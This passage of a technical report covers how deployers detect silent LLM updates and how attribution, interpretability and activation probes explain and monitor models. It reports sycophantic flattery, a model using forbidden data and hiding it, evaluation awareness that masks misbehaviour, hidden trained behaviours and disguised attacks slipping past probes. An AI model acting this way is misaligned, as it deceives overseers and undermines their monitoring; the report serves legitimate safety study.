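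The sensitivity the researchers achieved in the laboratory doesn't carry over directly to hourly monitoring. An ordinary 5% test run every hour would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a single endpoint. They avoided this by flagging a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. With that rule, they would probably have missed most changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, so their count of 37 may be too low.

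Detected changes averaged 0.86 per endpoint per year, but the rate varied by provider. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no detected changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint per year.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Most endpoints return only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. They set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, so the model should always choose the most likely token and give the same reply. But for a few prompts, which they call *border inputs*, the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations on the server determine which one the model chooses.

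Border inputs are sensitive because a low temperature exaggerates small differences. If the model's score for one token exceeds its score for the other by d, and the temperature is T, the probability of the higher-scoring token is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

With a perfect tie, d is 0 and each token has a probability of 50%. Suppose an update raises d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, one token's probability rises only to 50.2%. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%, and the model stops alternating between the two tokens. A prompt with a clear favourite would not reveal the change, because the model was already choosing the favourite every time.

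To find border inputs, the deployer sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one reply. It then sends each of these 50 times to establish the reference. For later checks, Chauvin and colleagues use five border inputs and send each three times. If one input gives the same reply all three times, that means little, because three tosses of a fair coin match a quarter of the time. If all five do so, chance is an unlikely explanation, since that would happen only about once in a thousand checks.

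This method reached an AUROC of 0.9 on TinyChange, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first token the model wrote.

In a separate trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger, newer one. The researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so the method was slower in practice than its sensitivity suggests. They also left out endpoints above a certain price, so the results provide little evidence about the most expensive models.

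The table compares the methods on TinyChange. The costs assume hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the deployer needs | Yearly cost | AUROC | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | Text and an answer key | $332 | 0.878 | Changes that don't affect those answers |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | $146 | 0.670 | Very small changes |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.915 | Endpoints that return no probabilities; changes that appear only after the first token |
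| Border inputs | Text and control of the temperature | $2.20 | 0.9 | Hidden reasoning; endpoints without ties; changes that appear only after the first token |

The last row comes from a later experiment with nine models instead of five, so a small difference in AUROC between it and the other rows means little. In that experiment, Model Equality Testing did better at temperature zero, with an AUROC of 0.88 for $67 a year. The group that developed the two cheapest methods also built the benchmark, which consists of changes much smaller than replacing one model with another. Model Equality Testing may be sensitive enough for a deployer worried mainly about replacement, and it examines longer answers to prompts from the deployer's own work.

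### Problems that vendors' own checks missed

Vendors know when they change a model, but they can still overlook the effects. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

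The developer Willison (2025) highlighted OpenAI's admission that its offline evaluations of the update had "generally looked good". In A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, adds that the testers had instructions to look at tone and style but no explicit instruction to look for sycophancy.

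OpenAI already knew that it had changed the model, so a change test would not have helped it. It lacked a measure of sycophancy, and user approval was a poor substitute because people may like answers that flatter them. A deployer using the same model would have needed both a change test to detect the update and an output monitor with a category for sycophancy to identify the problem.

By contrast, Anthropic's problem later that year lay in its servers, and the faults took weeks to find. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that, from 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error more common on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Two other faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally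 inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most likely token.

Users complained from early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback until late that month. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Customers learned on 12 September, 38 days after the routing error began, that Anthropic had found the causes, according to its incident report *Model output quality* (2025).

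Customers' own change tests might not have done much better at first. If a deployer had sent 15 test requests a day, as in the border-input trial, while 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, there would have been only an 11% chance that at least one test request went to them, and a single odd reply would have looked like random variation. At 16%, the chance would have been 93%, but the rate reached 16% only in its worst hour. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some customers had repeated problems while others, perhaps including those running tests, saw none.

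Change tests are therefore better at detecting an update that affects every request than a fault that affects a few. To find intermittent faults, the deployer has to check live outputs. A rule that flags unexpected alphabets would have caught the stray Thai and Chinese characters, whichever model had produced them. Anthropic has since added a similar test to its release process and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

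### After an alert

A change test doesn't show whether the change matters. In the insurer example, the wording of the letters changed completely, but the decisions were the same. Chauvin and colleagues found a real case in their log-probability data, where the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text. Gao and colleagues found that the MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in programming accuracy differences, so a deployer can't use it to measure lost quality.

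After an alert, the insurer should first repeat the fixed prompts from its admission procedure and look for differences that affect customers. If it finds any, it has to repeat the labelling as well. Checking the prompts first can save time. At 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, an insurer with three endpoints would get two or three alerts a year, and labelling 1,000 outputs after each would take about 85 hours in total.

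The absence of an alert is weaker evidence. A vendor could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model, although Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to its reputation if customers found out would outweigh the benefit. An update could also go undetected without any deception, because it changed only long answers or because the test was too weak. The insurer can make evasion harder by including ordinary requests from its own work among the test prompts. Even when a contract promises notice of changes or a fixed version, these tests give the insurer some way to check that the vendor has kept its promise.

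When the insurer openly switches to another vendor, the test is unnecessary because the insurer already knows the model has changed. It also can't reuse its border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues found that a border input for one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model. But finding new ones took fewer than 1,500 requests on most endpoints, and setting up the monitoring cost less than a cent per endpoint at the prices in their trial. The insurer can therefore have a new reference on the first day and use it to detect the next silent update. It still has to measure the new model's error rate by other means.

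## Feature attribution and mechanistic interpretability, one model at a time

The insurer can use change tests to detect that a model has changed and labelled outputs to measure how often its answers are wrong, but neither method shows why a model gave a particular answer.

Suppose the letter model refuses a claim for storm damage to a roof. Two sentences in the claimant's file might explain the refusal. The owner last repaired the roof in 1998, and she reported the damage after six weeks. The roof's age may be a fair reason to refuse, but the delay isn't, because the policy allows three months for reporting damage. A reviewer can mark the letter right or wrong and still be unable to tell which sentence influenced the model more. Even if the letter gives a reason, the model may have relied on something else.

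Researchers have two families of methods for this problem. *Feature attribution* scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. *Mechanistic interpretability* studies the computation inside the model that turns input into output. Both can reveal things that counting outputs can't, but only about one model at a time.

### Dividing an output among the inputs

In attribution, a *feature* is a part of the input, such as a word, a sentence or a number on a form. A common way to score features is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features join the input one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it joins. This credit depends on which features are already there, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

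φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i. There are n features, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only those in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

In the roof claim, let the output be the probability that the letter refuses the claim. It is 0.1 with neither sentence in the file, 0.5 with only the first (the old roof), 0.3 with only the second (the late report) and 0.9 with both. Adding the first sentence before the second raises the probability by 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.5. Adding it after the second raises the probability by 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.9. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.5. The second sentence raises the probability by 0.2 if added first and 0.4 if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.3.

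The two values add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. On their own, the sentences would add 0.4 and 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. The insurer has reason to worry, because the late report should have had no effect.

### Querying the model or using its internals

The insurer could get these four probabilities by editing the file and sending it to the model again. Methods of this kind, like the black-box explainers that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, only query the model. *SHAP*, the best-known method based on Shapley values, can also work this way. It usually fills in a missing feature with values from a set of reference inputs, because many models can't run with part of the input missing.

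An exact answer requires a query for every combination of features. With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a file of 20 sentences needs more than a million queries. Analysts therefore usually sample some of the possible orders. For a medical file of 200 sentences, 100 random orders take about 20,000 queries. If the full file has 6,000 tokens and an average query contains about half of them, explaining one summary takes about 60 million tokens, which would cost $120 at $2 per million. Scoring ten long passages instead of 200 sentences needs only 1,024 queries for an exact answer, but the result is less specific.

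If the endpoint returns text without probabilities, the insurer also has to send each version of the file several times or sample more orders.

Gradient methods avoid most of these queries by using the model's weights. A *gradient* measures how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every input number at once. (A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers.) *Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input x′ to the real input x:

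φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the path

An analyst might use 50 points on the path, whether the file has 20 sentences or 200. But a deployer that rents its model can't do this.

A query-only method is model-agnostic in the sense that the same program runs on any vendor's model. Its explanations are not. Suppose the insurer sends the same four versions of the roof claim to another vendor's model:

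| Sentences in the file | Current model: probability of refusal | New vendor's model: probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Old roof only | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Late report only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley value of the old roof** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Shapley value of the late report** | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Both models refuse this claim 90% of the time, so an output monitor would find no difference between them here. But the new model relies mainly on the late report. It would refuse 60% of otherwise similar claims with a sound roof and a late report, twice as many as the current model. If the insurer kept the old explanation after the switch, that explanation would be wrong about the main reason for refusals.

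### Whether the scores are right

An attribution is *faithful* if it reflects what the model actually does. A plausible explanation may not be faithful, since readers may find it convincing only because a person would have reasoned that way.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference inputs. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own effect.

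Suppose, for example, that a model uses only the size of a claim to decide whether to refer it to a person. For a claim of £10,000, the probability of referral is 0.5, and the average over the reference claims is 0.3. Completeness requires the SHAP scores to add up to the difference, so the claim's size, as the only feature, gets a score of 0.2. The score would be the same whether a slightly larger claim made referral more likely or less likely.

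Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many features. For almost any behaviour near the input in question, they could construct a model with that behaviour and any score they liked, by changing what the model does for inputs far away. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't tell two opposite models apart. Formally, any test based on such scores has

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

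in the worst case. If a test catches at least 80% of the models that respond to a feature, there will be models that ignore the feature and that the test wrongly flags at least 80% of the time. A biased coin would do as well.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a very simple family of models, the sign of the score was wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used attribution methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and to find features that had little effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on these practical tasks. Plain gradients and LIME, the query-only method of Ribeiro and colleagues, could do better on simple tables of data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

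None of these tests used language models, and the theorem concerns features that can take many values, whereas a sentence is either in the file or not. A similar loss of information still occurs. Imagine a third model that, as before, refuses the roof claim with probability 0.1 when the file mentions neither the old roof nor the late report, and 0.9 when it mentions both. With only the old roof the probability is 0.9, and with only the late report it is 0.7. The Shapley values are 0.5 for the old roof and 0.3 for the late report, the same as for the current model. But deleting the sentence about the old roof lowers the current model's probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.3, and the third model's only from 0.9 to 0.7.

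Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. If the insurer wants to know whether the letter would still refuse the claim without the late report, it can delete that sentence and run the file again instead of computing a Shapley value.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution can fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, and suggests scoring the group as a whole. In a claim file, the words "six", "weeks" and "late" mean little on their own, so the insurer would probably do better to score whole sentences or passages.

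### Tests on language models

More recent work on language models has mostly shown how hard it is to test faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that the scores predict the effect of changing the input, and that the changed inputs resemble the model's training data. Gradient methods fail the first condition because the effect of a tiny change is a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Methods that remove parts of the input fail the second. For example, a claim file with half its sentences missing is unlike a normal file, and the model may respond to the gaps.

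The usual tests don't all measure the same thing either. In one, the researcher deletes the highest-scoring features and checks how far the output falls. In another, the researcher keeps only those features and checks whether the output stays about the same. A third test is whether the scores add up to the change in the output, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that complete methods pass it automatically. The Shapley values for the roof claim would pass it too, although they don't reveal the difference between the current model and the third one.

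Some faithfulness tests let the model see more of the text under one attribution method than under another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) finds that this happens when methods differ in their average score, and adjusts the scores so that each method leaves the same expected amount of information.

Deletion can also understate a sentence's influence. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested explanations of generated biographies by removing the sentences each method selected. The model could still write plausible text from what it had learned in training, which limits how much the output can change. This probably matters less for a private claim file than for a well-known person's biography.

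A deployer can therefore use attribution to find sentences worth checking, but should confirm each one by editing the input, because two attribution methods that agree may share the same fault.

### Features inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability starts from the model's activations. Many researchers believe that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations, and that it represents more concepts than there are numbers in its activations. Each number then helps represent many concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little.

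A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

h is the activation, dⱼ is the direction for entry j, and zⱼ is how strongly that entry is active. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction while keeping most of the z values at zero. Researchers call the entries features too, although these features are inside the model and are not parts of the input. An SAE that Google released for one layer of its small Gemma-2-2B model has 16,384 of them.

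The SAE's features come without names, so researchers have to find out what each one represents. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how one team did this for a feature they named "toxic persona". The training documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. Among prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards, those that gave the assistant a new character activated it most. The team then activated the feature artificially and read what the model wrote.

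That last step matters because the other evidence is only correlational. A feature may be active whenever the model writes a refusal without affecting the refusal. In an *ablation*, the researcher sets the feature to zero and sees whether the output changes. In *steering*, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracts it.

Attribution scores are a poor substitute for these interventions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared SHAP and other scores for SAE features with the effects of ablation and steering. It also tested the scores on pairs of texts that differed in one known expression of sentiment. The scores identified the relevant signal with an AUROC of 0.792 when the expression was inserted, but only 0.520, barely better than guessing, when it was deleted. This would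 seriously limit their use to an insurer that wants to know why a summary omitted a diagnosis.

An *attribution graph* links features into a chain of causes for one output. Its nodes are the active features, and its connections estimate how much each one contributed to the next. For the roof claim, a graph might run from the words "after six weeks" to a feature for lateness, then to a feature for breach of policy, and finally to the word "unfortunately". Researchers can ablate the lateness feature to check whether the refusal disappears. Building and reading such graphs takes skill. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the products of the company's own SAEs and attribution graphs as complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret carefully.

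A steering experiment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model) shows that a feature's name can be misleading. Researchers took a case in which the model had searched a computer for passwords it wasn't supposed to use, and steered a feature named "unsafe and risky code". When they suppressed the feature, the model searched less and did the task by ordinary means. When they moderately strengthened it, the model more often judged the task unsafe and refused, so it also searched less, although someone going by the name alone would have expected it to search more.

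### What the outputs of Claude Mythos Preview did not show

The same system card reports a finding that Anthropic could not have reached by counting outputs. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in simulated situations where it could misbehave. If the model suspects a test, it may behave better than it would in real use. Sometimes it writes down this suspicion, and an output monitor can count those cases. Anthropic wanted to know how often the model suspected a test without mentioning it.

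A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) turns a model's activations into sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, on the assumption that these contain what was in the activation.

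Anthropic first removed the simulations that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. In the rest, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being in a test, and in most of those the model wrote nothing about it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. For comparison, Anthropic applied the method to about 2,700 turns from its own staff's programming sessions. Seven of these (0.3%) showed hidden awareness, and none showed it openly.

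In one simulation, a credit union customer asked to add a beneficiary to an account and hinted at suicide. The model replied with crisis line information, and its written reasoning treated the customer as a real person in distress. The NLA, however, described the conversation as an AI safety test, which a reviewer with only the text would have had no reason to suspect.

Anthropic then tested whether such awareness affects behaviour by suppressing the internal representations associated with being tested in an earlier version of the model. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Its good results on harmful instructions and misuse therefore seem to depend partly on its suspicion that it was being tested.

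However, the 7.6% is not a measured failure rate, because NLAs sometimes invent details that are not in the text. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the NLA. Nobody has reference answers for what a model suspects, so Anthropic can't correct the figure for errors the way the insurer corrects an LLM judge's flag rate with human labels. The large gap between tests and ordinary use is more informative than either percentage, though Anthropic notes that real high-stakes conversations might also produce more false suspicion than programming sessions.

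Internal analysis can also help separate an accident from a deliberate act. An earlier version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it without disclosing that it had done so. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features associated with cheating became active only after the answer appeared, and features associated with avoiding suspicion became active as the model widened its stated margin of error to look less certain. An output monitor with a category for "used forbidden data" would have recorded one failure, without distinguishing the search from the submission.

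In a more controlled test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor had to find the motivation without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools.

### What a new model requires

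Very little of this work applies directly to the next model. Researchers have to record the new model's activations, train another SAE, work out what its features represent, build new graphs and repeat the interventions. They also have to train a new NLA, because an NLA consists of copies of the model it describes.

Copying the old feature names to a new dictionary doesn't work, because feature 4,000 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 4,000 in another, even when both SAEs are for the same model. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) cites research by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their random starting values learned substantially different features from the same data.

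A feature's effect can also change while its meaning stays much the same. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often shifted during the later stages of training Mythos Preview, and its researchers couldn't explain changes in behaviour just by measuring which features had become more active. A steering result from one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when the two share most of their training.

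A *crosscoder* can reduce the work by learning one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a direction in model A and another in model B, and analysts compare the lengths of the two:

R = length in A / (length in A + length in B)

If the lengths are 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.9 and the feature belongs mostly to A. If they are equal, R is 0.5 and the models share it. An analyst replacing A with B can start with the features that only B has, without examining the whole dictionary.

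*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied crosscoders to models from different developers. Earlier work had used them only to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features and miss the differences, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening or suppressing the Qwen feature changed how much Qwen censored sensitive topics.

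Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama flatter users, translated it through the shared part of the dictionary, and added it to Qwen's activations. Qwen then began to flatter users in much the same way. So what an analyst learns about one model can help with another, at least for some concepts.

This saves only part of the work. The crosscoder had 131,072 features, and in the main comparison 5% were exclusive to one model, which leaves thousands to examine. Training it took 100 million pairs of activations, and a third model would need another crosscoder. In an artificial test with known answers, the new design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but generally produced more false alarms. The analyst also needs activations from both models, so the old model has to remain available.

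Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that this kind of comparison could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release, though only OpenAI could have run the comparison.

### The same weights at lower precision

Duan tested whether a deployer's SAE dictionary for an open model remains valid when the model is quantised but not retrained. He ran the same text through the original 16-bit model and versions with 8 to 4 bits per weight, applying the same fixed SAE to each. He counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the original and quantised models had a correlation above 0.9.

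He compared this with *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original, but almost a fifth of the features no longer matched. At 6 bits, only half of the features still matched, while perplexity was 4% worse in one test and 3.5% better in a second test that gave the model more context. A deployer that checked only perplexity might have kept using the old dictionary at either bit width.

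Most of the affected features blurred rather than vanished. At 6 bits, none had a correlation below 0.5. The survival figures also depend on the cutoff. On Pythia-70M, the other model in the study, 62% of features survived 6-bit quantisation at a cutoff of 0.9, and 80% at 0.8.

A feature's peak activity predicted whether it survived. On Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activity survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. A deployer could therefore check in advance whether the features it relies on have low peak activity.

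Duan studied two small models and a simple simulated form of rounding, while commercial systems often use more careful methods. The original Gemma model had a perplexity of 46 even in the second test, which is high for a model of its size, so the apparent improvement at 7 bits may be partly due to the set-up. He didn't test whether the blurred features still affected behaviour in the same way. The study is a good reason to repeat the internal checks after quantisation, but it doesn't show that a safety analysis would fail.

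### Comparison with output monitoring

The methods differ in what the deployer has to supply and in what it learns:

| | Output monitoring | Feature attribution | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text | Text for query-only methods; weights for gradient methods | Weights and activations |
| Cost per model | A labelled sample, for example 1,000 outputs | Up to thousands of queries for each answer explained, or some tens of gradient passes | Training a dictionary, interpreting its features and testing them by intervention |
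| Question answered | How often do the outputs fail? | Which parts of this input influenced this output? | Which internal features contributed, and does the output change without them? |
| After a switch | Categories remain; the deployer measures the baseline and the monitor's error rates again | Query-only programs run at once, but every explanation has to be redone | Nearly everything starts again; a crosscoder helps if both models are open to inspection |

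Most deployers can't use these methods themselves because they lack the access listed in the table. An insurer that rents models through endpoints can't train an SAE on them or build an attribution graph. It can read what the vendor has published, such as the section comparing models' internals in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, but it can't repeat the analysis on its own letters or on a later unannounced update.

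Even with access to a model's internals, NLAs would take too much compute for routine use. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run one over every token of a long transcript. Activation probes take much less compute, but they may not keep working after a model update.

A bigger objection is that explanations don't give a failure rate. Suppose the insurer explains ten wrong refusals and finds that the late report strongly influenced eight of them. The insurer looked only at failures, so the model might still handle almost all late reports correctly.

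Output-based methods can also detect some hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily admit to. An automated investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs helped little with any group of models, and steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

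Neither kind of tool was reliable on the hardest models. The text-based tools helped mostly with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and helped little with those that had learned it from examples and then been trained more strongly not to confess. The study did not test NLAs, but one of its two strongest interpretability tools was a similar method that describes activations in words, so newer tools of this type might narrow the gap.

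Reading the outputs may be enough to compare two versions of a model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the stable version, using an SAE-based method and a simpler LLM-based one. The two methods were about equally accurate. Both detected that the preview used more tables, though the SAE method described this as more "pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters". The researchers counted tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers, compared with 0.7% of the stable version's. The SAE method described an increase in mathematical notation more explicitly than the LLM method did.

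Output monitoring cannot replace internal analysis when two different causes would produce identical text, as when a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. But many practical questions about causes don't require access to the model's internals. For example, the insurer can take 200 random files that mention a late report, delete the sentence that mentions it from each, and run the model on both versions. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 24 claims (12%) with the sentence and six (3%) without it. If 1,500 of the quarter's 30,000 letters concern late reports, the sentence accounts for about 135 wrong refusals.

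This takes 400 queries and people to check the answers, and it gives the insurer a cause and an estimate of how often that cause matters. When the insurer gets another vendor's model, it can rerun the same 400 prompts, but it can't assume the result will be the same.

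## Whether monitors that read a model's internals survive updates and swaps

Explaining a single answer takes too much work for the insurer to do it for every letter. An activation probe needs so little computation that it can score every request or answer as the model processes it. But training a probe requires labelled examples, so a deployer with access to a model's internals would like to keep the same probe after the model changes.

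### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B). To build a probe, an analyst chooses a layer, runs a few hundred labelled texts through the model, and records the numbers at one token or averages them over several. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights that best separate the two kinds of text. The score of a new text is

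score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where the x values are the activations, the w values are the weights and b is a constant. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so this sum is the only extra cost.

In a model with just two activations, unsafe requests might produce (3, 1) and safe ones (1, 3). A probe with weights 1 and −1 would give them scores of 2 and −2. In another vendor's model, these activations might be reversed, with unsafe requests producing (1, 3) and safe ones (3, 1). The same probe would then flag the safe requests and let the unsafe ones through.

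Bakker and Louizos tried moving probes directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer. On trivia questions, the moved probes had an average AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. Probes used on the model they were trained on averaged 0.97.

### Probes in use at Google

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. The researchers scored each monitor by a weighted error rate that penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. Their preferred probe had an error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests, but Flash cost more than 10,000 times as much to run.

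The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. An attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight than others, missed 10% and 88%, respectively. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up one nine-thousandth of a plain average, so it barely affects the score.

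The preferred probe averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. A variant that used the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none of these attacks but wrongly flagged 44% of the ordinary prompts, because a longer text has more tokens that can trigger a false alarm. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute to train.

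Kramár and colleagues also paired the probe with a prompted language model. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and the language model decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty was large. Neither monitor was reliable against disguised attacks. When a language model rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the preferred probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

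These probes monitor requests, so they can't measure how often Gemini's answers are wrong. Their accuracy fell on long prompts even though the model stayed the same. If a probe suddenly does worse, a deployer should therefore check whether the requests have changed before blaming an update.

### Fine-tuning and quantisation

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests how an unchanged probe performs after the model changes. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal data. A fourth task, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, was to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

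He then applied twelve updates, five kinds of quantisation and seven of fine-tuning. All the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small add-on called an adapter while leaving the original weights unchanged. Three of these updates kept the adapter separate, and three merged the same adapters into the model's weights. The seventh, QLoRA, trained an adapter on a model already quantised to 4 bits.

With probes at six layers, each trained on five samples, this gave 2,520 cells, or combinations of model, task, update, layer and sample. Three kinds of quantisation were available only for Qwen. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

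| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
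| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantisation did little harm, but fine-tuning caused a large drop in roughly half of the cells. Merging the adapter made almost no difference, which suggests that the damage comes from the changed weights rather than from how the deployer serves them.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because the 2,520 cells come from only 84 combinations of model, task and update, and many of the same probes failed under different kinds of fine-tuning. The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough that it still holds, but a deployer shouldn't expect exactly 43% on another model.

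In Duan's earlier study, only 12% of the sparse-autoencoder features on a Gemma model still matched after 4-bit rounding. The quantisation result may differ because that study used a cruder form of rounding, and because a probe depends on one weighted sum, which may stay stable even when many separate features change.

### Which probes to check first

The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect:

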